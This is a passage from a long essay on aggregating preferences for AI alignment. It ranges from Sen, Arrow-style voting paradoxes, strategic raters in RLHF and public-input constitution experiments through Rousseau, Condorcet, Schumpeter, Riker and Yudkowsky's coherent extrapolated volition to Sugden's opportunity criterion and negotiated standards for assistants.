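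The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended such exclusions in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished filters on outcomes, such as a constitution that forbids certain laws whatever voters want, from filters on which preferences are counted. In an AI system, a ban on threatening letters would be an outcome filter, and removing the 6 points would be an input filter. The input filter is much harder to apply, because a vote for the threat doesn't show whether the voter was spiteful or just desperate for daylight.

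Some wishes interfere with other people's lives without being malicious. Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respecting such wishes can conflict with personal freedom. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

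If each man decides about his own reading, then nobody reading it beats the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd man. In symbols,

$$\text{lewd} \succ \text{nobody} \succ \text{prude} \succ \text{lewd}$$

so every outcome violates either one man's freedom or a unanimous preference.

Ratings can create the same conflict, because paid raters mostly judge answers meant for other people. A rater may vote against a frank answer about sex because she dislikes the thought of others reading it. If the designer ignores each man's wishes about the other's reading, Sen's circle disappears, and only the lewd man reads the book. But the neighbour's wish not to receive a threat is also about what someone else's assistant does, and ignoring it would be unfair. The designer therefore has to decide, without guidance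 from the votes, which wishes about other people's affairs should count.

### Voting to move the result

So far the raters have been honest. But two of the nine voters who rank B first in the opening example could have made B win the Borda count by moving their second choice, C, to last place. C would then have 23 points and B would still have 24.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this weakness is general. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and a voter who doesn't know how others will vote may find such opportunities hard to exploit.

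Raters can also manipulate scores. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest score makes the average 5, but a score of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what she wants. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. More generally, misreporting never helps a rater who only wants to bring the median closer to her own view. But the median also ignores how strongly an honest rater dislikes the answer.

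Measured by distance from her preferred score, this rater gains one point by lying. Designers of auctions call the most that someone could gain in this way her regret:

$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{\hat v_i}\, u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is her honest report, *v̂<sub>i</sub>* is any other report she could make, and *v*<sub>−*i*</sub> is what everyone else reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how researchers train auction systems to keep regret low, using a second algorithm to search for profitable lies. A weak search misses some of these lies, so a system can seem safe in training and still reward dishonest bidders.

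*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods can learn a badly misaligned policy even if only one rater misreports. But a method that never rewards misreporting can do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters. The researchers propose a version of the median that is approximately safe from manipulation and approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

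Paid raters usually have little reason to care which answer wins, but users, companies and political campaigns may care a great deal, so the risk grows as developers draw more on open voting. It also affects some rules more than others. The worst-off rule, which is designed to protect people who are badly off, rewards anyone who can appear to be badly off. In the hedge example, the impatient users could claim that the chat is worth 0 to them, and the rule would then switch to the firm letter, which they prefer.

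### Asking the public

If no rule is neutral, a developer could ask the public to make some of these choices. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative in age, sex, income and region, voted on rules for an AI chatbot and proposed their own on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

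The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles and trained a model on it. About half of the list's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public's list emphasised impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and the two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude's constitution.

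Anthropic and its partner still made many of the decisions. They chose the population, wrote the first statements, removed some submissions as irrelevant or duplicated, and rewrote the rest for training. They also chose the voting rule, which required a statement to have support in both of the opinion groups Polis had found to be included. Statements that put the common good before individual liberty failed this test, as did statements that put liberty first. The rule was a reasonable way to find common ground, but it left the public's model without guidance on one of the questions that divided the public.

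In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked the narrower question of whether people's preferences matched its Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and gave their reasons. Their rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft possible changes. It adopted some and turned down others, including a more permissive approach to tailored political content. Because OpenAI wrote the prompts, chose the participants and decided which changes to accept, the participants were advisers. That may be the right role for them, since 1,000 people recruited for a survey have no obvious mandate to bind everyone else, but it leaves OpenAI responsible for the Model Spec even where they agree with it.

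### Are all the rules equally arbitrary?

Arrow proved that every rule without a dictator gives up some desirable property, but the choice of rule still matters because some of these losses are much worse than others. Nobody defends a reward model that scores an answer below one that every rater likes less, but many people would accept a rule under which a third option sometimes affects the order of the other two.

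The remaining choices are also open to argument. A worst-off rule makes sense for advice to people in danger, because a bad answer could kill someone, while a few extra warnings only annoy the rest. It makes much less sense for the default length of a recipe, where majority support or a personal setting would do. Someone who disagrees with the designer's choice can explain what is wrong with the rule and whom it hurts.

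The rules sometimes agree. In the hedge example, highest average and majority support gave different answers until the neighbour's losses were counted. Counting them brought the threat's average below zero, and both rules then favoured the firm letter. Excluding spite had the same effect. A designer can run several rules on the same ratings and debate which rule to use only when the results differ.

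This reply shows only that a designer can have good reasons for a rule. Other people may have good reasons for a different one, and the designer's position at the company doesn't make hers better. She also can't avoid the choice by leaving it to the training software because, as An and Du point out, the software applies a voting rule of its own.

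## Can anyone claim to know the true will of a people?

The winners of a vote often say that the people have spoken. This claims more than that a rule picked their option, because it suggests that the losers misjudged what the people wanted. Rousseau gave this claim its best-known form in *The Social Contract* (1762). A similar idea appears in a proposal to have a very powerful AI system act on what humanity would want if it were wiser. In this section, a people's true will means what such a theory says they want as a body, rather than the result of a vote.

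### A village with a flood bank

Suppose 100 households live behind a flood bank that needs repair. Each household wants it repaired but would like the other 99 to pay. If the village granted every household's private wish, nobody would pay and the flood bank would collapse.

Rousseau calls the sum of private wishes the will of all. The general will concerns only the common interest, and he says we can find it by removing the parts of the private wills that cancel each other out. Scholars disagree about what this arithmetic means, but it makes sense in the village. Each household's wish for an exemption conflicts with everyone else's. If we remove those wishes, the households still share a wish for a repaired bank that everybody pays for.

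Rousseau's general will has to come from everyone and apply to everyone, so the villagers can't use it to single out a household they dislike. For their vote to reveal it, they also have to be well informed and not form factions. Rousseau warns that if they vote in blocs, there are only as many votes as there are blocs.

For Rousseau, a citizen who votes on a law is judging whether it accords with the general will, not whether she likes it. (OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters for a similar judgment when it told them to work out what the writer of a prompt had wanted.) If she loses, she learns that she was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau adds that if she had won, she would have got something other than what she willed, and so wouldn't have been free.

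This is plausible for a villager who voted against the repair because she thought the old bank would hold. She wanted the village to be safe and may have been wrong about how to achieve that. It is much less plausible for a villager who voted against it because she can't afford the tax. Her vote reflected her own situation, and 60 votes on the other side don't show that she was wrong about it.

### "Forced to be free"

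Rousseau says that the whole community will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this means only that he will be "forced to be free". He is discussing a free rider, who wants the rights of a citizen without the duties and thinks others will hardly miss his contribution, so the phrase is less sinister in context than it sounds. Rousseau would compel him because a law that binds everyone protects each citizen from depending on any other individual. If the richest household could refuse to pay for the flood bank, its neighbours' safety would depend on its goodwill.

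The historian Jacob Talmon argued in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952) that Rousseau treats the general will as an objective truth that exists whether or not anybody wills it. A leader who claims to know this truth can overrule people in the name of their own freedom, as Berlin also feared. Some passages support this reading. Rousseau says the people always want their own good but don't always see what it is. He therefore brings in a lawgiver of exceptional intelligence, who can't persuade ordinary people by argument and has to appeal to divine authority instead.

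But the lawgiver has no power to make laws. Rousseau says nobody can be sure that one person's will matches the general will until the people have voted on it freely, so a leader may not announce the general will without a vote. He also denies that representatives can will on the people's behalf, and mocks the English for thinking themselves free when they are free only during parliamentary elections. On a procedural reading, the general will is what citizens decide when everyone votes, the law applies to all, and factions don't control the result.

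The procedural reading is the better guide to who may speak for the people, but it has two weaknesses. First, someone has to judge whether the conditions held, and a leader who loses can always say that factions corrupted the vote. Second, Rousseau's remark that the outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will becomes hard to understand. If the general will is whatever the procedure produces, her only mistake could be failing to predict the result. For her to have made a more important mistake, there must be a right answer that the vote helps to find.

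### How 101 mediocre judges become a good one

The Marquis de Condorcet supplied the mathematics for this idea in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and *n* voters, an odd number, each get it right with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of them are right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem at work:

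| Voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.55 | Majority right if *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large group of voters who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is reliable, because their errors partly cancel out. If they are each slightly less accurate than a coin toss, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

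The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld used Condorcet's jury theorem to interpret Rousseau in *Rousseau's General Will* (1988). If citizens judge what serves the common good, and are right more often than not, the majority's verdict is good evidence that the minority is mistaken.

How good it is depends on the margin. If *p* is 0.55 and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a majority that wins by *m* votes is right with odds of

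$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^m$$

A vote of 56 to 45 gives odds of about 9 to 1 that the majority is right, so an outvoted citizen should probably change her mind. But a vote of 51 to 50 gives the majority only a 55% chance of being right, which is no better than asking one person. Losing a vote therefore doesn't prove that she was mistaken, even when all the theorem's conditions hold. Rousseau thought that the most serious decisions should require near unanimity.

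These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the 101 voters get their opinions from three newspapers with similar numbers of readers, and each newspaper is right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only about 57% of the time, because the voters express only three independent judgments. Rousseau warned that factions have this effect. Voters who share misleading evidence can also be right less than half the time, and nobody can tell from the votes alone whether this has happened.

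Above all, the theorem requires a right answer. There is one when villagers judge whether a flood bank will survive the winter, but there may not be one when they choose between spending the village's money on the bank and spending it on a school, even if everyone agrees about the costs and the risk of flooding. A defender of the theorem could reply that there is still a fact about which choice serves the common good, but if the villagers disagree about what the common good is, the 101 of them aren't judging the same question. Likewise, a majority of raters can be good evidence about which of two answers gives the correct date, but not about which letter of condolence everyone should prefer.

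### Schumpeter on manufactured will

In "The Classical Doctrine of Democracy", a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argues that there is no common good on which everyone could agree, because people have different ideas of what life and society should be. Some Americans wanted their country to arm itself and fight for what was right all over the world, while others thought it could serve humanity only by solving its own problems. A compromise would have spoiled both ideals. Even people who agree on an aim can disagree about how to achieve it. People who all want health, for example, disagree about vaccination.

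Schumpeter also argues that most citizens have no definite political will to add up. People are sensible about what they deal with every day. A shopper knows what shoes she wants, and a lawyer examines a brief carefully. But the same lawyer will accept statements in his newspaper that he would never accept from opposing counsel. Schumpeter thinks this is because the private citizen can do almost nothing about national affairs. The citizen belongs to an unworkable committee made up of the whole nation, so he puts less disciplined effort into political problems than into a game of bridge.

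Parties and interest groups can create the opinions they claim to be obeying. They use advertisers' techniques but face fewer checks, because a smoker eventually notices that a cigarette is bad, whereas a voter rarely gets to test a policy. Schumpeter concludes that, to this extent, politics creates the popular will rather than being driven by it.

This is Carroll and colleagues' problem of a system that changes what its users want, but on the scale of a country, and it has the same complication. Schumpeter writes that a people can be "fooled" step by step into something they don't really want, so he needs some notion of what they do really want. He admits that genuine wishes are hard to distinguish from manufactured ones, since past influences, including propaganda, also shaped the genuine ones. For his purposes, he relies on clear cases.

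Schumpeter gives the example of Napoleon, who in 1801, as a military dictator, made an agreement with the Pope that restored Catholic worship in France while keeping the Church under state control. Schumpeter thinks the French wanted this but could never have voted for it. Anticlericals would have refused to concede so much, devout Catholics would have demanded more, and peasants who wanted their priests back would have feared for the land they had gained in the Revolution. His evidence is that the settlement helped to make the regime almost universally popular. But Napoleon had closed most of Paris's political newspapers the year before, so his popularity may have been partly manufactured. And if Schumpeter is right, a dictator discovered the people's will better than a vote could have, and aspiring dictators would like to claim they can do the same.

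Schumpeter's attack on the common will doesn't depend on this example. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* accepts that people's preferences are too messy and too easy to manipulate for mass democracy to realise a common will as he defines it. But it argues that people can still keep some control over their government between elections, by constraining it through a constitution and contesting its decisions.

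### Riker's cycles

The political scientist William Riker thought that votes would not reveal a popular will even if every voter had a definite opinion. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he used "populism" to mean the view that a vote shows what the people want and that the government should therefore do it. He traced this view to Rousseau.

He pointed out that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as three rules did with the 23 voters at the start of the previous section. If all three rules are fair, none of their winners has a special claim to be the people's choice. Those ballots also contained a cycle, in which most voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When there is a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can choose the result:

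| First vote | Winner goes on to face | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C |
| B against C | A | A |
| A against C | B | B |

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Voters and politicians can also misrepresent their preferences, and Riker argued that observers usually can't tell whether they have. He concluded that vote results have no clear meaning as expressions of a popular will. He saw the value of elections in sometimes letting people remove their rulers.

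Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that this doesn't follow if voting is a way of finding a right answer. When two rules disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the other may still be reliable. We should then ask how often each rule is right and under what conditions. They also argued that Riker's argument undermines his own view, because if election results are arbitrary, elections will remove good officials as readily as bad ones and so can't protect anyone from bad government.

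The second reply succeeds against Riker's strongest claims, because he needs votes to carry some information about what people think of their rulers. But the first reply works only if there is a right answer, which Schumpeter denied, and it doesn't help with disputes in which people simply want different things.

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) challenges Riker by arguing that cycles are rare in practice. If voters chose at random among the six possible rankings of three options, about 9% of large electorates would have a cycle, and the share would grow with the number of options. But real voters' rankings follow patterns. For instance, most people who put a socialist party first put a conservative party last, and even a modest amount of such structure makes cycles much rarer. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?* (1992), Feld and Grofman checked the ballots from 36 real elections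 and found hardly any cycles.

Mackie also re-examined claims of historical cycles by Riker and others, and argued that almost all of them were mistaken. One concerned a 1956 bill to give federal money to American schools. The House of Representatives adopted Adam Clayton Powell's amendment denying the money to segregated schools, then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed that the original bill would have passed. If so, there was a cycle, because a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended one. Mackie argued that the original bill probably lacked a majority too. In that case, most members preferred no bill to either version, and there was no cycle.

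Nobody recorded the members' full rankings, so Riker and Mackie both had to infer them from a few recorded votes and the politics of the time. Both reconstructions are therefore uncertain, but this weakens Riker's argument more because he needed these cases to show that cycles are a real danger. The ballot data independently support Mackie.

Cycles are rare, but that doesn't establish that a people has one will. Without a cycle, some option beats every other by a majority, but that doesn't make the minority want it. The result also doesn't show how people would have voted on options that nobody offered them.

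### Populists who can't lose

Jan-Werner Müller uses "populism" differently from Riker. In *What Is Populism?* (2016), he argues that populists claim they alone represent the people. They therefore regard their opponents as corrupt, and citizens who support those opponents as not truly belonging to the people. In Müller's view, criticising elites isn't enough to make someone a populist, since most opposition politicians do that.

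A populist can maintain a claim of this kind whatever the election result. He can say after a win that the people have spoken, and after a loss that the real people are a silent majority or that elites prevented them from expressing themselves. Müller gives the example of Viktor Orbán, who said after losing the 2002 Hungarian election that the homeland couldn't be in opposition.

Müller doesn't blame Rousseau for the populist's claim to know what the people want, because Rousseau required citizens to take part in forming the general will. The populist thinks he already knows, because he has an idea of what a real Hungarian or a real American is like. When actual citizens disagree, he treats them as exceptions.

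A populist therefore differs from an ordinary politician in how he responds to contrary evidence. If a politician says "most voters want lower taxes," a vote or a survey could show that he is wrong. A populist can dismiss such evidence because he has defined the people to exclude anyone who disagrees with him.

### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a very different way to find out what people want as a body. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was considering a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human being, and asked what its builders should have it do. His answer was that it should predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree. The conditions have four parts, which he explains mostly through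 a hunter-gatherer called Fred:

| Humanity's wish if we … | Example |
|---|---|
| knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
| thought faster | Someone's plan for getting a banana uses an elaborate system of ropes, and another week's thought would reveal a simpler one |
| were more the people we wished we were | Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but wants to be free of hatred and would later be horrified |
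| had grown up further together | The system predicts how people would influence one another, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell |

The first part resembles Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed self who knows that milk won't help a dehydrated traveller. The last part is closer to Rousseau, because it concerns what people would come to want as a community. But Rousseau's citizens vote, whereas the AI system would predict people's wishes from detailed models of their minds.

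Yudkowsky designed the proposal to keep the programmers' values out. He was alarmed by colleagues who wanted to give an AI system a short list of moral principles and never asked what would happen if the list was wrong. To find a better approach, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who feared making a mistake, and asked what advice he would give them. They would ignore advice to be liberal, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other not to trust its present opinions and to consult all of humanity. He concluded that he should follow this advice himself.

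The programmers would therefore get no more say than anyone else. They wouldn't even include a bill of rights, because Yudkowsky thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Humanity's predicted wishes could also replace the first version of the system with something else. Before anyone irrevocably started the system, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, so the programmers could stop the project but not steer it. If their definition failed, they could try others, up to three in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6).

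That figure covers only the choice among three finished definitions. Writing them would take many more decisions, about which parts of a mind to model, how to improve them, and in what order. Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers' choices may have enormous effects, and writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that the builders "do not directly impress their personal values" on the system. The word "directly" matters because the proposal removes the programmers' opinions about particular moral questions but not their opinions about method.

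### Who counts as humanity?

The most obvious matter of opinion in the method is whose minds to model. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that Yudkowsky edited, proposes everyone now alive, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals, the dead or people not yet born.

Yudkowsky's main reason for excluding animals is that they don't need votes of their own. If we ought to care about them, better-informed humans will realise it and protect them, and if we ought not to, giving them votes would make a mistake permanent. He acknowledges that the same reasoning would justify modelling only the people who build the system, since they too would look after everyone else if that turned out to be right. To avoid this conclusion, Arbital adds a political argument. Living people could oppose a project that ignored them,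 and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that rival groups might agree on without a fight.

That is a sensible way to prevent a conflict, but it makes membership depend partly on who can cause trouble. Children and isolated tribes can't cause much, so Yudkowsky gives other reasons to include them, such as that they will live in the resulting future and that ignoring them would be unkind. Both reasons also apply to many animals. A commenter on the page doubts that the boundary is as obvious as it looks. People might argue for weighting votes by present influence, or for including future generations or everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which gives them a reason not to cooperate.

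Equal votes also allow a bad majority to win. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might be selfish even on reflection, and might permit people to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to design the system to rule this out, because he thought doing so would amount to taking over the world. The Last Judge could only switch the system off.

The later version, described on Arbital, relies less on trust and suggests a check in stages. The system first works out what everyone would want if they were better informed, then checks whether the project's contributors, also better informed and weighted by contribution, could accept the result. If they couldn't, the system repeats the first step after removing every part of people's decision-making that would ignore others if it had unchecked power. The contributors then get a second veto, and if they use it, the system shuts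 down.

I think most people would prefer this version if the alternative really were mass torture. But it gives a veto to the idealised values of the people who build and fund the system, which is much of what the original design was meant to avoid. The filter on selfish wishes resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences. The filter is easy to defend, but it is a moral judgment the designers make in advance.

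### Which way is up?

The instruction to model people as they wish they were is appealing in Fred's case because he wishes to be free of hatred. Someone else may sincerely wish to be harder on unbelievers, or less troubled by pity. A system that followed the instruction would then strengthen attitudes that most of us hope will weaken. More knowledge might change that person's mind, but only if the system adds the knowledge before it applies the wish. The order can therefore matter, as it did for the woman who compared life in a convent with life as a musician. Modeling people as a community requires further choices, because what they come to believe together depends on who talks to whom.

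Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine how the system would improve them. He saw that this could be circular, since nobody can define wisdom as whatever she would call wisdom if she were wiser. He proposed starting from improvements that seem less controversial, such as more knowledge, asking what definition of wisdom people would then choose, and repeating the process. The programmers would still have to pick the starting point, and he acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different stable answers, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind as long as the result was "a Nice Place to Live", but people would judge that by standards that might also depend on the starting point.

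Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden. It defends the method by arguing that people who disagree about morality could agree on a procedure before anyone knows its result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to find out by experiment.

People might well agree on those terms, but the comparison assumes there is a right answer, which may not be true of values. An experiment can show that both scientists are wrong because the electron has a mass whatever they think. Yudkowsky himself later described the difference in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing about how AI systems learn. He says that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back". But many different sets of goals can each be stable on reflection, and reality doesn't correct a system for having the wrong one. If the same is true of human values, two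 careful versions of the procedure could produce different accounts of what humanity wants, with nothing to show which was mistaken. The existence of a right answer was also the condition that mattered most for Condorcet, and without one it isn't clear what a better procedure would find more reliably.

### When wishes don't converge

Yudkowsky's system would leave people's options open where their predicted wishes diverge. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks the system should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill our lives with them.

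Arbital uses pizza toppings as an example. Nearly everyone would presumably object to an AI system that killed them to make paperclips, but people disagree about toppings, so the system should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to them. This answer works well for pizza but less well for issues such as abortion or meat-eating, where leaving things as they are favours one side and somebody would have to decide what counts as leaving an option open.

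Yudkowsky suggests that agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If the system only added up strengths, the minority would win whenever its members cared more than six times as much. The builders would need a common scale to make that comparison, and they couldn't work out how to construct one from a complete record of everyone's brain alone. Two days after describing these rules, he decided they might make the original design too hard to replace, and declared his essay "already obsolete".

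A system can also try to settle disagreements by bargaining, but the result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Arbital describes an objection from Thomas Cederborg to a version in which, if there is no deal, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 1% of people would want to create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. Without a deal, the expected value for everyone else is roughly

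$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

so they would accept a deal worth nothing at all to them, and the 1% could demand almost the whole future. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough to reject that starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

Humanity's wishes might also not agree on anything important. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted this as a possible answer and said that the builders mustn't force agreement. According to Arbital, if people's wishes didn't agree even about being killed to make paperclips, the builders had probably chosen a silly definition and should think again. That seems fair for such an extreme case. But if builders can reject a definition because it yields no agreement, they will tend to keep one that yields some, whether or not that agreement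 is real. Yudkowsky therefore warns against trying a dozen definitions, since the one that finally passed would probably have better-hidden flaws.

### Fred's protest

By the time of the Arbital version, Yudkowsky no longer recommended coherent extrapolated volition for a project's first advanced AI system. He thought builders should first make a system for limited tasks, and could agree in advance to attempt it with their second. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it unworkable on a first try, because what the system must learn is too complicated to teach without a chance to correct mistakes.

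Yudkowsky never meant people to use the idea on one another. In 2004 he wrote that our ability to predict what others would want is too unreliable, and our urge to interfere in their lives too strong, for us to go beyond what they would readily accept. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He made an exception for a superhuman AI system because he thought it might be able to make such predictions reliably. But since no one can yet build a system known to do so, a company that claims to know what its users would want on reflection is in the same position as the politician.

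## Can designers do without a claim to know what users really want?

A company can avoid the politician's position by no longer claiming to know what its users would want on reflection. Several proposals are meant to make this possible by giving the designer a different aim. In some, the designer judges an arrangement by the options it gives people, or by whether the people it affects could agree to its rules. In others, the designer asks people what matters to them and lets them check the result. In this section, a true preference is any want that a designer attributes to a person but that she has neither stated nor accepted as her own.

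### More options, whatever she picks

The economist Robert Sugden, a leading critic of preference purification, would judge an arrangement by what it allows people to choose. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden defines opportunity independently of preferences. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person has more opportunity if she can choose everything she could choose before and something else as well. For two menus *A* and *B*,

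$$A \subset B \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ offers more opportunity than } A$$

An economist can apply this test to someone whose choices change with her mood or with how the options are displayed. The test doesn't use those choices, so nobody has to decide which of them shows her true preference.

Sugden also addresses his advice to different people than Thaler and Sunstein do. They wrote that "we" should help people get their retirement savings right. Sugden points out that hardly any of their readers design pension schemes, and that most would more naturally say, "They should try harder to help us get it right." He looks for rules that each person has reason to accept if everyone else accepts them too. Such rules can include compulsion, and he suggests that a society might need to require some saving because people who save nothing can later vote for workers to support them.

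However, Joe can choose cake or fruit wherever they are placed on the counter. Moving the cake changes what he eats but not his opportunities, so the criterion gives the cafeteria director no guidance about the display. Similarly, a company could offer forty personalities for its assistant, knowing that most users would keep the default. Users would have more opportunity, but the company would still decide how the assistant spoke to most of them. Even Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, always had the opportunity to stop watching.

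Sugden does object to some of the ways sellers exploit their control over the options they offer. They may make prices needlessly complicated, advertise a bargain they barely stock, or demand a decision before the customer has had time to think. He would require clear prices, including the price of the cartridges a printer needs, and cooling-off periods after rushed decisions. He might also require calorie counts on menus, but wouldn't consider them a failure if people kept ordering the same food.

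A company could follow these rules by telling users that it tuned the default to win their approval and letting them compare that default with an alternative. Someone would still have to decide when a menu is too confusing, but that is a judgment about what users can understand, which is less contentious than a judgment about what they want.

But longer menus don't always help. According to Collins, Sugden accepts that people choose worse from long lists of pension or insurance plans, partly because they have no preferences among the plans beforehand. Opportunity alone provides no standard for calling those choices worse. An assistant faces an extreme version of this problem, since it could answer almost any question in millions of ways and can show only a few.

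### Standards for a job

A designer therefore needs a standard for answers as well as for menus. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes taking this standard from the system's social role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and an assistant should do what a good assistant does.

They think developers already do something like this without describing it correctly. InstructGPT's raters judged how well an answer met certain criteria, such as truthfulness, much as a dog show judge picks the best terrier without wanting one. On this view, a paid rater's votes are evidence about a standard. A designer who uses them makes no claim about what the rater wants for herself, so the important question becomes who set the standard.

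Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the standard for an assistant might include not assuming that a user's preferences in one situation carry over to another. When the user faces a hard choice between very different options, the assistant would help her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would also give her values priority over a passing request when the two conflict, and refuse to help her harm other people. The assistant still has to infer some of what she wants to give her values priority, but it does so under rules that don't depend on her preferences, including a rule to be uncertain.

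Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy an assistant that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting only users' votes would leave out the writers who hold the copyrights. A negotiated agreement could give those writers a veto, because their objection is reasonable regardless of how many of them there are. People can also agree on a rule like this without agreeing on how to compare a reader's pleasure with a writer's loss.

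An obvious objection is that whoever can best do without an agreement will get the better terms. Suppose a company and its users could gain 10 between them by agreeing on how an assistant handles private conversations. Without an agreement, the company can release the assistant anyway and gain 6, while the users gain nothing. A standard solution from bargaining theory, due to John Nash, picks the shares *c* and *u* that maximise

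$$(c-6)(u-0) \quad \text{with } c+u=10$$

The company gets 8 and the users get 2. If neither side could gain anything without the other, each would get 5. Both deals leave everyone better off than no deal, so mutual benefit isn't enough to make an agreement fair.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are aware of this. They say the parties should benefit relative to a fair starting position, and they lean towards the stronger requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. In the example, users could object that the company should never have had the option of releasing the assistant without them. But the researchers leave open how to decide which starting positions are fair, and today's AI companies would bargain from the positions they already hold.

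If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules they would have agreed to. This avoids long negotiations, and people already fill gaps in contracts this way. But a designer who relies on it is again predicting what people would accept under better conditions, which is the kind of claim the proposal was supposed to avoid. Another suggestion is to let each group run its own system where this does little harm to others, which would allow for different preferences about the length of a recipe but not about threats to neighbours.

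The proposal is a research programme, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no experiment in which people negotiated standards for an AI system. They do have a good argument against maximising humanity's total preference satisfaction instead. Someone would have to choose how to weigh people's preferences against each other, and people would probably find it harder to agree on those weights than on a list of rules.

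### Interviews, cards and votes on wisdom

One way to find standards is to ask people directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent wanted to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and in the third, a user asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

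GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If she offered a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or when she had acted on it herself. The aim was to find out what she pays attention to when making such a choice, apart from purely practical considerations. GPT-4 wrote the result on a "values card", which she could edit until she was satisfied. One card might have the chatbot look for actions that affirm the girl's autonomy, and another might have it look for older people in her life who could give her perspective. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

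The participants then compared cards. Each read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count value A as wiser than value B in a situation if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, for example because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with something else.

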